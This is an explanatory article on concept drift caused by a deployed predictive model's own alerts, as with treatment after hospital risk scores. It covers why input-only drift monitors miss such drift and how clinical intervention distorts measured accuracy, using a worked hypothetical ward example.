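# Concept drift caused by a deployed model's own predictions and interventions

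## What does it mean for a model to change the outcomes it predicts?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient will deteriorate or a borrower will default. People who act on a prediction often do so to change the outcome. If a doctor treats a patient because of a high risk score, the treatment may prevent the event, and the hospital's records will then show a high score with no event. The standard theory of predictive models doesn't account for this, because it assumes that future cases follow the same pattern as past ones whatever the model predicts about them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when their use changes the data the model is later used on. Often the change is in the relation between the inputs (the facts that go into the model) and the outcome (the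 event it predicts, as someone later records it), which is a case of concept drift.

In a hypothetical hospital ward, a model scores each of 1,000 patients once, using vital signs and laboratory results, and raises an alert for 200 of them. Without treatment, 80 of those 200 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 800. Staff treat 150 of the alerted patients, and treatment works for half of those who would otherwise deteriorate. Assuming that staff do not pick out the worst cases, 60 of the 150 would have deteriorated without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 30 of them. The ward therefore records 50 alerted patients deteriorating instead of 80.

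This result depends on how often clinicians intervene on an alert and how often the intervention works. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) vary both fractions in a simulation on a published hospital model in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The product of the two is the fraction of events prevented among alerted patients, which on the ward is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 37.5%. If staff ignore the alerts or the treatment doesn't work, the product is zero and outcomes don't change. Ansari and colleagues use the term "confounding medical interventions" for treatments that a prediction triggers and that alter the outcomes later used to judge it. Their example is a model of HIV risk, which is meant to get preventive drugs to people at high risk. Each infection the drugs prevent leaves a person with a high score who never became infected.

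### Inputs, outcomes and two kinds of change

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The data a model meets follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often, such as how many patients on the ward have a fast pulse, low blood pressure or a raised white cell count. P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. A risk model is an estimate of P(Y | X).

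Covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) unchanged. If the ward starts to admit older and sicker patients, the model may raise 300 alerts instead of 200, but an alerted patient still has a 40% chance of deteriorating if no one intervenes. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, the ward admits the same mix of patients with the same vital signs and the model still raises 200 alerts, but the share of alerted patients who deteriorate falls from 40% to 25%.

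Papers define "concept drift" differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students have learned, uses the term only for a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses it for any change in the data over time and separates "real" drift from "virtual" drift, or covariate shift. Its example of virtual drift is weather, which changes how cars look in pictures without changing what a car is. Here, concept drift means a change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

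P(X) and P(Y | X) can each change for reasons unrelated to the model. A new pathogen or drug, for example, may change how dangerous a given set of vital signs is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) classes such causes as exogenous, with population ageing as its example, and distinguishes them from endogenous shifts, which result from decisions or actions that the deployed model prompts. Endogenous shifts can also affect either factor. A triage system may alter when patients come to hospital, which changes P(X), while a warning that leads to successful treatment changes P(Y | X).

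The distinction matters because the two causes can produce identical records. Suppose the ward had no model, and a new drug, given only to visibly sick patients, cut the event rate in the high-risk group from 40% to 25%. The chart would look the same as when alerts lead to the treatment. The drug makes the 40% estimate out of date, so the hospital should lower it. With alerts, 40% is still the correct estimate of these patients' risk if nobody acts, which is what a doctor deciding whether to act wants to know. Switching the model off would distinguish the cases, because the event rate would return to 40% on the ward with alerts but stay at 25% on the ward with the drug. In real hospitals, both causes are often present. Ansari and colleagues include a scenario in which a model and a new laboratory marker arrive at the same time and push doctors towards the same treatment.

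### Three routes from a prediction to the data

A model changes the outcomes it predicts most directly when someone acts on a prediction and the action affects what happens. This can occur in a hospital when a prediction leads staff to treat a patient. It can also occur in schools. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra resources on them, hoping that more will graduate than predicted.

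Real alerts may not change outcomes as neatly as the ward's do, and trials of them have had mixed results. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary results from CONCERN, a randomized trial of an early warning system, in which mortality fell by 35.6% and length of stay by 11.2%. Those figures had not yet been peer reviewed. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, describe two randomized trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. In both, the alerts changed what doctors did but did not improve patient outcomes overall. In the first trial, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was higher with the alerts (15.6% against 8.6%). So an alert may lower P(Y | X), raise it, or leave it unchanged, and a hospital cannot tell which just because doctors responded.

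A model can also change whether anyone records an outcome, without affecting the patient's health. For example, an alert may prompt a blood test that reveals a kidney injury doctors would otherwise have missed. Suppose, in a variation on the ward example, that the condition shows up only in blood tests, that nobody treats it, and that doctors used to test a random half of all patients. They would have found 40 of the 80 cases in the high-scoring group. Once the alerts begin, they test every patient who triggers one and find all 80. The recorded event rate in that group doubles from 20% to 40%, although no patient is any sicker.

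The problem is more severe in lending. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so, as Fybish and Susnjak note, a model that guides approvals leaves only approved cases in future training data. An untested patient is usually recorded, falsely, as not having the condition, whereas a refused applicant has no repayment record, so an analyst can at least see that the data is missing.

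Finally, people may change their inputs. Loan applicants who learn that a bank marks them down for having many open credit lines can close a few without becoming any more likely to repay. Economists and computer scientists study this behaviour as strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues simulated it on a public credit dataset. Each simulated applicant shifts the changeable inputs to lower the predicted risk, by an amount that depends on how hard they are to change, and the true outcome stays the same by assumption.

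Even under that assumption, P(Y | X) changes. Suppose 100 applicants have many credit lines, of whom 20 will default, and 100 have few, of whom 5 will default. A representative half of the first group, including 10 who will default, then close enough lines to join the second. The group with few lines now has 150 members, of whom 15 will default, so its default rate has risen from 5% to 10% although no one has become more likely to default.

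In this last case, a bank can get some warning from the inputs, because it can notice that applicants with many credit lines have become rare. Treatment and testing are the main concern because they can change P(Y | X) without changing P(X), and so may give no such warning. The ward's patients arrive with the same vital signs and get the same scores as before, and the changes all happen afterwards. P(X) can shift too, because many hospital systems score a patient every hour or so, and treatment after the first alert alters the pulse and temperature used in later scores. The ward avoids this by scoring each patient once.

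### The distribution map

Perdomo and colleagues represent the dependence of data on the deployed model with a function D, called the distribution map. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that would result from deploying it. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every model. On the ward, a model that never raises an alert yields the untreated data, with 80 events in the high-risk group, and the current model yields data with 50. A third model that raised alerts for a different 200 patients would yield another distribution.

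The definition deliberately does not specify how deploying a model changes the data. It also assumes that deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times, so it does not cover a new pathogen or a staff that slowly learns to trust the alerts. In a later overview, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), two of the theory's founders, count this simplicity as a virtue and point to extensions that relax it. D(θ) does not describe the data being collected until the world has settled after deployment, and the time this takes can vary widely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's model treats them.

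For the ward a narrower version is enough. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study the case in which a prediction changes the outcome and leaves the inputs alone. This excludes applicants who adjust their credit lines. The joint distribution under model θ becomes

P(x) × P(y | x, ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's prediction for inputs x. The model now enters only through ŷ. For the ward this comes down to four numbers. High-scoring patients deteriorate at a rate of 40% without an alert and 25% with one. The others deteriorate at 2.5% without an alert and, if staff responded in the same way and the treatment worked equally well on them, at about 1.6% with one. Only two of the four ever appear in the ward's records once the model is running, namely 25% and 2.5%, because the model always raises an alert for the first group and never for the second. Anyone who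 wants the 40% has to get it some other way.

Outcome performativity also assumes locality, meaning that a patient's outcome depends on that patient's score and nobody else's. This is reasonable for a drug in ample supply but less so for nursing time. A nurse can't be at two bedsides at once, so an extra alert for one patient could worsen the outcome of another who has none. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about schools, where helping one pupil may leave less help for another. The assumption fails for traffic, because each driver's journey time depends on the predictions that every other driver received.

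### Predictions that undo or confirm themselves

A prediction can be self-negating, making the predicted outcome less likely, or self-fulfilling, making it more likely. Fybish and Susnjak give an example of each from hospitals. One model predicts readmission, and a high score triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The other predicts death, and a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Self-fulfilling predictions also occur in lending. A bank that sees a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

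A self-negating prediction can still be correct. Suppose that patients have a 40% risk without treatment, that treatment halves the risk, as before, and that the chance of staff treating a patient equals the risk the model reports. If the model reports 40%, the actual risk is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 32%, so the forecast is too high. If it reports 33.3%, the actual risk is also 33.3%, because the forecast already accounts for the treatment it prompts.

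On the ward, by contrast, staff respond to an alert and not to the number behind it. Suppose the model raises an alert when it reports a risk of 30% or more. Three quarters of the patients are then treated, and the event rate is 25%. If the model reports a lower risk, no patients are treated and the event rate is 40%. The model therefore cannot report any risk for these patients that matches the event rate that follows.

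### The ward's model before anyone acts

The data depend on the model in use, so a statement about accuracy has to specify which data it is about. The natural starting point is the outcome without the model, meaning what would have happened to each patient if staff had not seen the prediction. For the ward, these outcomes give the following counts.

| | Would deteriorate | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
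| Alert | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model raised an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it raised no alert, here 780 of 900, or 86.7%. Both group patients by outcome, while the predictive values group them by whether the model raised an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have the outcome, 80 of 200, or 40%. Negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who do not have the outcome, 780 of 800, or 97.5%. A nurse responding to an alert wants the positive predictive value. It is lower than the other three values, but the ward's overall event rate is 10%, so patients with an alert have four times the average risk.

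Two further measures evaluate the model's score as well as its alerts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. Ranking by chance gives 50%. If the ward's model output only alert or no alert, its AUROC would be 83.3%, counting ties as half. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that gave 40% for every alerted patient and 2.5% for everyone else would be well calibrated on these counts. Once staff began to treat, 25% of the alerted patients would deteriorate, so the model would no longer be well calibrated.

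The table is possible only because the example is invented. On the ward, nobody gets the treatment without an alert, so the outcome without the model is the untreated outcome. In most hospitals, doctors were treating such patients long before the model, on their own judgement or because an older warning system told them to, and the historical data already reflect that treatment. Logan Ellis and colleagues tested the effect of this using records from King's College Hospital in London. They measured how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours on its own. Age did far better than haemoglobin, which did no better than chance. Their explanation is that low haemoglobin can signal a haemorrhage, which doctors can treat, whereas they can't treat age. The experiment is deliberately crude, and it does not show how well haemoglobin would have predicted death if doctors had left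 anaemia untreated. It does show how a hospital could discard a useful warning sign because its doctors respond to it well.

### How the idea developed

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"), he argued that economic forecasts could not succeed through theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. Replies came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections in which voters shift toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which are not published and so have no effect, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the simplest form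 of the answer. Let the outcome be a function R of the prediction, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that its graph crosses the diagonal where prediction and outcome are equal, and a prediction at the crossing point comes true after publication. The proof shows that such a prediction exists but not how to find it. It also requires R to be continuous, and a fixed alert threshold makes R discontinuous.

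Statistics and machine learning mostly went on without this argument, and the problem surfaced again where models had begun to guide treatment. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warned that the distribution of the outcome may change as clinicians respond to a model's predictions, so a good model may seem to get worse because it works. Perdomo and colleagues presented their general theory at a machine learning conference in 2020. In an appendix, they took an existing table of applications prone to concept drift, from fraud detection to music recommendation, and marked those in which predictions would naturally cause drift. Kim and Perdomo's narrower version followed in 2022. Two surveys came out in the winter of 2025–26. Fybish and Susnjak screened several hundred records and kept 84 works. Kehrenberg and colleagues concentrated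 on the mathematics. They reported that the literature is largely theoretical and that most of its experiments add an invented reaction to the model to a real dataset. They knew of no study that had built a distribution map by deploying one model after another and recording what happened.

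## Why can a monitor that sees only the inputs miss the change?

Inputs are the easiest part of a deployed model to monitor because they arrive with every case, before any outcome does. An input monitor compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. This method can detect covariate shift, but when a model's alerts change outcomes without changing the inputs, it misses the change no matter how much data it has.

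### What an input monitor computes

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which the monitor compares a reference window of cases from a stable period with a window of the most recent cases. It may first summarise each window, for example by clustering the cases. It then calculates one number for how much the windows differ and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold. Larger windows make the number less noisy but delay the alarm.

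Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) as the distance. An analyst sorts cases into bins by, say, income, and writes pᵢ for the share of reference cases in bin i and qᵢ for the share of recent cases:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is zero when the shares match, and as a rule of thumb, analysts commonly treat values above 0.2 as drift. The alternative is a two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The analyst chooses the false alarm rate, often 5%. Images and other high-dimensional inputs need to be compressed first. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) got the best results in *Failing Loudly* by compressing inputs with a pre-trained classifier and then running two-sample tests.

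The same calculations work on a model's scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, combined four monitors for a credit model. They tracked the PSI of six loan features, the PSI of the score, the uncertainty of the predictions, and the confidence of the predictions.

### Why the chance of an alarm stays the same

Let A be the reference window and B the recent one. A monitor computes a statistic T(A, B) and raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold c. Let α be the false alarm rate, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed.

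Since T and c are fixed, the chance of an alarm depends only on the distribution of A and B. Both windows contain inputs and no outcomes, so if cases are independent, P(X) settles that distribution completely. Now suppose P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. A and B then have exactly the distribution they would have had if nothing had changed, and so

P(T(A, B) > c) = α

The argument holds for any window size and any choice of T. Some tests will detect any difference in P(X) if they get enough data, but here P(X) has not changed.

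Monitoring the model's scores adds no information beyond the inputs. As long as the model stays the same, the score is a fixed function f of the inputs, so any statistic of f(A) and f(B) is also a statistic of the input samples A and B. The same is true of confidence, entropy and any combination of them.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, limits how much a change can raise the chance of an alarm from a monitor that sees only the inputs. However far the outcomes have moved, the increase is at most the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The distance must cover all the inputs in a window jointly, because a monitor could in principle detect similar patients arriving in clusters even if each patient looked the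 same as before. Sanderink does not claim the impossibility result as new, since researchers on data streams have long separated changes that show in the inputs from changes that don't.

Suppose the ward's reference window holds 1,000 patients whom the model scored before staff could see its alerts. Each month, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate compares the share of new patients who trigger an alert with the share in that window. The table compares the ward before the alerts, the ward with alerts and treatment, and a ward that admits sicker patients and treats nobody. A wrong call is an alert without deterioration or a deterioration without an alert.

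| | Before alerts | Alerts lead to treatment | Sicker patients, no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Chance that the input monitor raises an alarm | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Alerted patients who deteriorate | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) | 120 (40%) |
| Wrong calls per 1,000 patients | 140 | 170 | 198 |

Over ten years of monthly checks, the monitor would raise about six false alarms whether the alerts prevented 30 deteriorations a month or none. Someone who could see the outcomes could detect the change in a single month, because chance would produce a gap as large as 80 deteriorations against 50 only about once in 700 times. If the patients were sicker, the monitor would almost certainly raise an alarm, even though the model's predicted risk of 40% would still be right for the patients it flags.

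Experiments agree with the proof. Solozobov took 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club and flipped the recorded outcome for a growing share of them, from 3% of the 2009 loans to 25% of those from 2013 onwards. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings as on the untouched data. Since none of them reads outcomes, this confirms only that the software doesn't leak outcomes into their calculations. The readings on the untouched data are more informative. Solozobov trained the model on loans from 2008, and by 2011 the combined alarm had reached "critical", where it stayed until 2018. Changes in the borrowers were enough to keep it there, so it would have looked the same whether or not the relation between income and default had changed too.

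Sanderink ran a similar test on small photographs. A pooled measure of a classifier's expected errors separated corrupted batches of 10,000 images from clean ones with an AUROC of 95.5%. When the images stayed the same and only their labels changed, the AUROC fell to exactly 50%, which is chance level. For a model that ranks stocks, the pooled measure was little better than chance at identifying days when the ranking failed (about 55%), while an index built from realised returns reached 72%. The stock results come from one author's simulation on at most 100 companies, so they may not hold in other markets.

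### Methods that claim to need no outcomes

Some methods do more than raise an alarm and estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. The simplest assumes the model's own probabilities are correct. On the ward, 200 patients with a predicted risk of 40% and 800 with a predicted risk of 2.5% imply 140 wrong calls, which is correct before the alerts. The method also works for the ward with sicker patients, where it gives 198. Once staff treat alerted patients, the estimate is still 140, but the true number is 170.

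Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this is a general limit. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new unlabelled data can be worked out only if the old data, the new inputs and the analyst's assumptions together leave a single possible P(Y | X). Covariate shift is such an assumption, because it says that P(Y | X) has not changed. A treatment that follows an alert breaks that assumption by changing P(Y | X). The estimator Garg and colleagues propose was two to four times more accurate than earlier ones across many image and text datasets, but they say it must fail on some kinds of shift.

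Comparing two fixed models that used to agree can't reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because their disagreement is also a function of the inputs. Solozobov suggests that new disagreement without any change in the features would point to concept drift, but his own proof rules this out for fixed models. The comparison could work if one of the models kept learning from new outcomes, but detection would then depend on those outcomes.

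*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) claims to track changes in P(Y | X) "vicariously", without labels. Its method uses the classifier in the test to ignore input changes that don't matter for classification, which may well reduce false alarms. The method still monitors only inputs, so it can detect a change in P(Y | X) only when P(X) changes too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes unsupervised detectors in general as working on the assumption that the two often change together. This assumption is sensible for a new pathogen, which may bring different vital signs as well as different risks. It is least safe for a treatment that follows a prediction, because the model receives its inputs before anyone acts, so the treatment can change the outcome without changing those inputs.

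### What concept drift detectors need

Most methods called "concept drift detectors" don't look at inputs. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) divides the field into learner-based detectors, which track a model's errors and need labels, and distribution-based detectors, which compare windows of data and don't need them. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) states that "detectors do not observe drift itself". Detectors use statistics of a model's performance, so their results depend on which model supplies those statistics.

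The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), one of the detectors that Khan and Sadaoui review, measures the gaps between successive errors. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap and divides the result by that sum's highest value so far. It signals drift when the ratio falls below 0.90. On the ward, wrong calls rise from 14% to 17% of patients after treatment begins. If errors fall at random, the average gap shrinks from about 7.1 patients to 5.9 and the ratio falls towards 0.81, so EDDM would correctly signal drift. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data, although nothing is wrong with the model's estimate of untreated risk.

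Having outcomes helps with detection. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, introducing changes at known points. Twelve of them track a classifier's errors. ABCD(X), which uses only the features, ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly shuffled the features. When they changed the labels of one class and left the features alone, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14, while the version that tracks errors averaged 3.6. But the benchmark supplies every label immediately after the prediction, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

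By Solozobov's figures, lenders may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a loan defaults, and disputes over card fraud take 30 to 180 days. Delay is a smaller problem on a hospital ward, where staff know within days whether a patient deteriorated. The larger problem there is that staff act on the prediction before the outcome occurs, so the errors a detector counts are partly the result of treatment, which distorts every measure of accuracy. Semi-supervised detectors need labels for only a sample of cases, but they use the same altered outcomes.

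A rise in errors is also ambiguous. The error rate on the ward rises to 17% with treatment, which is concept drift, and to 19.8% with sicker patients, which is not. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls the connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague" and advises against using loss to monitor for drift in general. Iovine and colleagues treat detection as one-sided because, they argue, only a rise in error requires action. That is reasonable when the world changes by itself, but a self-fulfilling prediction can lower the error rate, and a one-sided detector will not flag the drop.

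### When the inputs do carry a trace

The proof requires P(X) to stay the same, but a model's effects sometimes feed back into its inputs. Fybish and Susnjak describe several such feedback loops. Their examples from hospitals and lending illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it.

A model's predictions can change its later inputs when staff record those inputs after acting on an alert. If a hospital scores patients every hour and nurses give fluids after an alert, blood pressure may rise and the next score may fall. Suppose treatment brings 100 of the ward's 150 treated patients below the alert threshold by the second reading. If the other patients' readings stay the same, alerts fall from 200 to 100, and a monitor on those readings would almost certainly raise an alarm. The fall is evidence that staff acted and patients responded, but it doesn't measure how many deteriorations were prevented.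 A drug can lower a fever without affecting the infection that causes it, and an infection may be under control before the fever goes. Patients who die or move to intensive care also drop out of later readings, which can make the remaining patients look healthier.

An input monitor comes closest to seeing outcomes when people return, because their earlier outcomes can then appear among the inputs. If follow-up care keeps patients at home, fewer new admissions will have a recent hospital stay on record. A borrower who defaults on an expensive loan will have that default on file at the next application. But these records cover only people who come back, and a patient who doesn't may be well, dead or in another hospital. The default on file may itself be a result of the high interest rate, and it doesn't show whether the borrower would have repaid a cheaper loan.

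Some models take treatments as inputs, such as whether a patient is on antibiotics or oxygen. If alerts prompt prescriptions, the share of patients on antibiotics rises, and a monitor can detect that quickly. On the ward, the monitor would show that 150 patients got treatment, but not how often the treatment worked. A new guideline unrelated to the model could cause the same rise.

Strategic behaviour changes the inputs by definition. In the earlier example of applicants who close credit lines, a bank would see 150 applicants with few lines where it expected 100. It would see the same inputs in either of two cases. If closing the lines did nothing for the applicants' finances, the group's default rate rises to 10%, as before. If it made them as reliable as the people they joined, the rate stays at 5%.

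Finally, a hospital can log what staff do after an alert, such as who opened it and what they ordered. The log shows whether staff responded in a way that could have changed outcomes. If nobody on a ward opens the alerts, the hospital can look elsewhere for the cause of a change there. The log can't show whether the alerts helped patients. In the two kidney-injury trials described earlier, doctors changed what they did after the alerts, but patients did no better overall. The log also can't separate the treatments that alerts caused from those that doctors would have ordered anyway.

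Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, argue that organisations should record the predictions too. They show that, under outcome performativity, a model trained on data from one deployment will generally be wrong under another, and that the error grows with the difference between the two deployed models' predictions. Without a record of past predictions, an analyst can't tell which outcomes arose under which prediction. Even with that record, the data may not be enough. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, analysts can't compare patients who have identical inputs but different predictions to see what effect the prediction had. On the ward, every high-scoring patient triggers an alert, so unless the hospital withholds some alerts at random, the log contains no high-scoring patients without an alert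 to compare with the 25% event rate.

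## What happens to measured accuracy when clinicians act on alerts?

A hospital can calculate its model's accuracy once outcomes are available. On the ward, measured accuracy falls when staff act on the alerts and prevent 30 deteriorations.

| | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Treatment kept 30 patients with alerts from deteriorating, so they now count as false alarms. Positive predictive value falls from 40% to 25%, and specificity from 86.7% to 83.9% (780 of 930). Sensitivity falls from 80% to 71.4% (50 of 70) because the model misses the same 20 patients as before, while fewer patients deteriorate overall. The AUROC, calculated from the alerts alone, drops from 83.3% to 77.6%. Negative predictive value stays at 97.5% because nothing has changed for the patients without an alert.

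The same arithmetic works for other models. Let q be the fraction of events among alerted patients that staff prevent, which on the ward is 0.375, and let S be the sensitivity without treatment. Then

observed positive predictive value = true value × (1 − q)

observed sensitivity = S × (1 − q) / (1 − S × q)

If clinicians prevent some of the events that alerts correctly predict, measured positive predictive value falls by the same proportion. Sensitivity falls more slowly, because prevented events also reduce the total number of events. If staff treated every alerted patient and the treatment always worked, both measures would be zero because every alert would be recorded as a false positive.

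When a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure, doctors can prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* and conclude that the models whose predictions lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy after launch.

This makes it hard to compare hospitals. If two hospitals use the same model on similar patients, the one where staff ignore the alerts will record a positive predictive value of 40%, and the one where staff respond will record 25%. Balcarcel and colleagues also worry that clinicians will lose trust in the model. A nurse who used to see no deterioration after three in five alerts now sees none after three in four, and she can't tell which patients stayed well because of treatment. If she and her colleagues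 stop responding, the positive predictive value returns to 40%, but 30 more patients in every thousand deteriorate.

Ansari and colleagues' proof that treatment leaves negative predictive value unchanged assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. But staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. In two of the paper's four simulated scenarios, clinicians treat patients less often when the model raises no alert, which breaks this assumption. Negative predictive value also changes too little to give much warning. If nurses on the ward spent so much time with alerted patients that 10 more of the 800 patients without alerts deteriorated, it would fall only from 97.5% to 96.3%, although the number of missed patients would have risen by half.

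### The same table from a model that has decayed

A model that really has become less accurate can produce the same 1,000 records on a ward where nobody acts on its alerts. Suppose many of the high-scoring patients have an infection, and a milder strain replaces the one in the training data. Patients arrive with the same fast pulse and raised white cell count, so the model raises the same 200 alerts. Staff ignore them all, but the illness is now less dangerous, so only 50 of the 200 patients deteriorate. The patients without an alert never had the infection, so 20 of them deteriorate, as before. Every measure of accuracy matches the ward where staff treated 150 patients.

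These are two of many possibilities, because the records show only that r × (1 − q) = 0.25, where r is the risk that alerted patients would face without treatment.

| Risk without treatment (r) | Share of events prevented (q) | Events among 200 alerted patients | The model's estimate of 40% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 50 | too high |
| 30% | 16.7% | 50 | too high |
| 40% | 37.5% | 50 | correct |
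| 50% | 50% | 50 | too low |

A harmful treatment would fit as well, since a 20% risk that treatment raises by a quarter also comes to 25%. Even with outcomes from a million patients, the hospital would know the 25% very precisely but still not know r or q.

The hospital should lower the estimate if a milder strain is the cause, and keep it if the risk without treatment is still 40%. If it lowered a correct estimate of 40% to 25%, these patients would fall below the ward's alert threshold of 30%, the alerts would stop, and the number who deteriorate would return to 80. In the last row, the model needs to predict higher risks, even though its measured accuracy makes them look too high already.

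Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. In their view, if clinicians usually follow it, poor measured accuracy may be a sign of success and a reason to use the model more widely. That conclusion seems too strong, because a record of what clinicians did doesn't show whether it helped patients. Clinicians could follow a decayed model's alerts just as often, even if the treatment they gave was useless.

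The hospital could instead assume that the 40% it measured before launch still holds. Ansari and colleagues point out that the hospital can't test this assumption, because the alerts hide the outcomes it would need. They add that the assumption often fails in hospitals, where patients, treatments and habits keep changing.

### How large the apparent decay can be

In a preprint, Ansari and colleagues measured the effect in two simulations. The first used real patient records and a published model that predicts deterioration on general wards. When the model flagged a patient who had not received an intervention, they used a chosen probability, the intervention frequency, to decide whether to mark the patient as treated. If a patient marked as treated had deteriorated, they used a second probability, the intervention effectiveness, to decide whether to delete the deterioration from the record.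 The model's scores stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the altered outcomes.

With the original outcomes, the AUROC was 0.86 and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) was 0.36. The AUPR summarises the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity across alert thresholds, and random scores would give an AUPR equal to the event rate. As frequency and effectiveness approached 1, the AUROC fell to 0.24 and the AUPR to 0.00.

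An AUROC of 0.24 is far worse than guessing. In the ward example, if staff treated all 200 alerted patients and the treatment always worked, the only remaining events would be the 20 among patients without an alert. No patient who deteriorated would then have a higher score than one who did not, and the AUROC would be 0.398. It can fall further when a model flags more patients, because each flagged patient who stays well has a higher score than every patient who still deteriorates. A value of 0.24 suggests that the simulated model flagged far more than the 20% of patients flagged on the ward, unless it ranked the unflagged patients worse than chance. The lowest figures therefore show the limit of the effect, and real hospitals are unlikely to reach them.

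The second simulation had a million invented patients and 100 invented clinicians, who differed in how likely they were to use the alerts, with an average of 65%. Ansari and colleagues ran it 100 times, giving the alerts more influence over treatment each time. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value in relative terms, and positive predictive value about 65% below. A true sensitivity of 80% would then appear as 48%, and a true positive predictive value of 40% as 14%.

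The ward's treatment rate rises by almost the same amount, 0.15, but its sensitivity falls by only 11% and its positive predictive value by 37.5%, in relative terms. Most of the difference comes from how well treatment works. It works half the time on the ward but is close to a cure in the simulation, where the equations imply that about nine in ten patients with a 50% risk would see that risk more than halved. If the ward's treatment always worked, sensitivity would fall to 50% and positive predictive value to 10%, relative losses of 37.5% and 75%. The Michigan percentages are therefore a fair guide to a model that triggers a very effective treatment, but they are too high for the modest effects that trials usually find.

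### When an alert creates the outcome it predicts

An alert can also make a model look better than it is if it prompts the action that hospitals use to define the outcome. The main example is sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. No single test can establish sepsis, so researchers usually identify it from patient records. They count a patient as having sepsis if a doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, which indicates a suspected infection, and laboratory values show that organs were failing.

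Suppose the ward's model predicts sepsis defined this way, and assume for now that no treatment prevents it. Before the alerts, 80 of the 200 high-scoring patients meet the definition. Another 30 have poor kidney values because of an old, unrelated illness, and nobody suspects an infection. Once the alerts begin, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for these 30 as a precaution, so they meet the definition too. That makes 110 recorded cases among the 200. Positive predictive value rises from 40% to 55%, sensitivity from 80% to 84.6%, and specificity from 86.7% to 89.7%, although the model is the same and no patient is any sicker.

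The two distortions can cancel out. If treatment also prevents 30 of the original 80 cases, the hospital again records 80 cases among 200 alerts, and every measure returns to its value before launch. A hospital reassured by these stable figures would miss both the patients its alerts helped and the patients mislabelled because of them.

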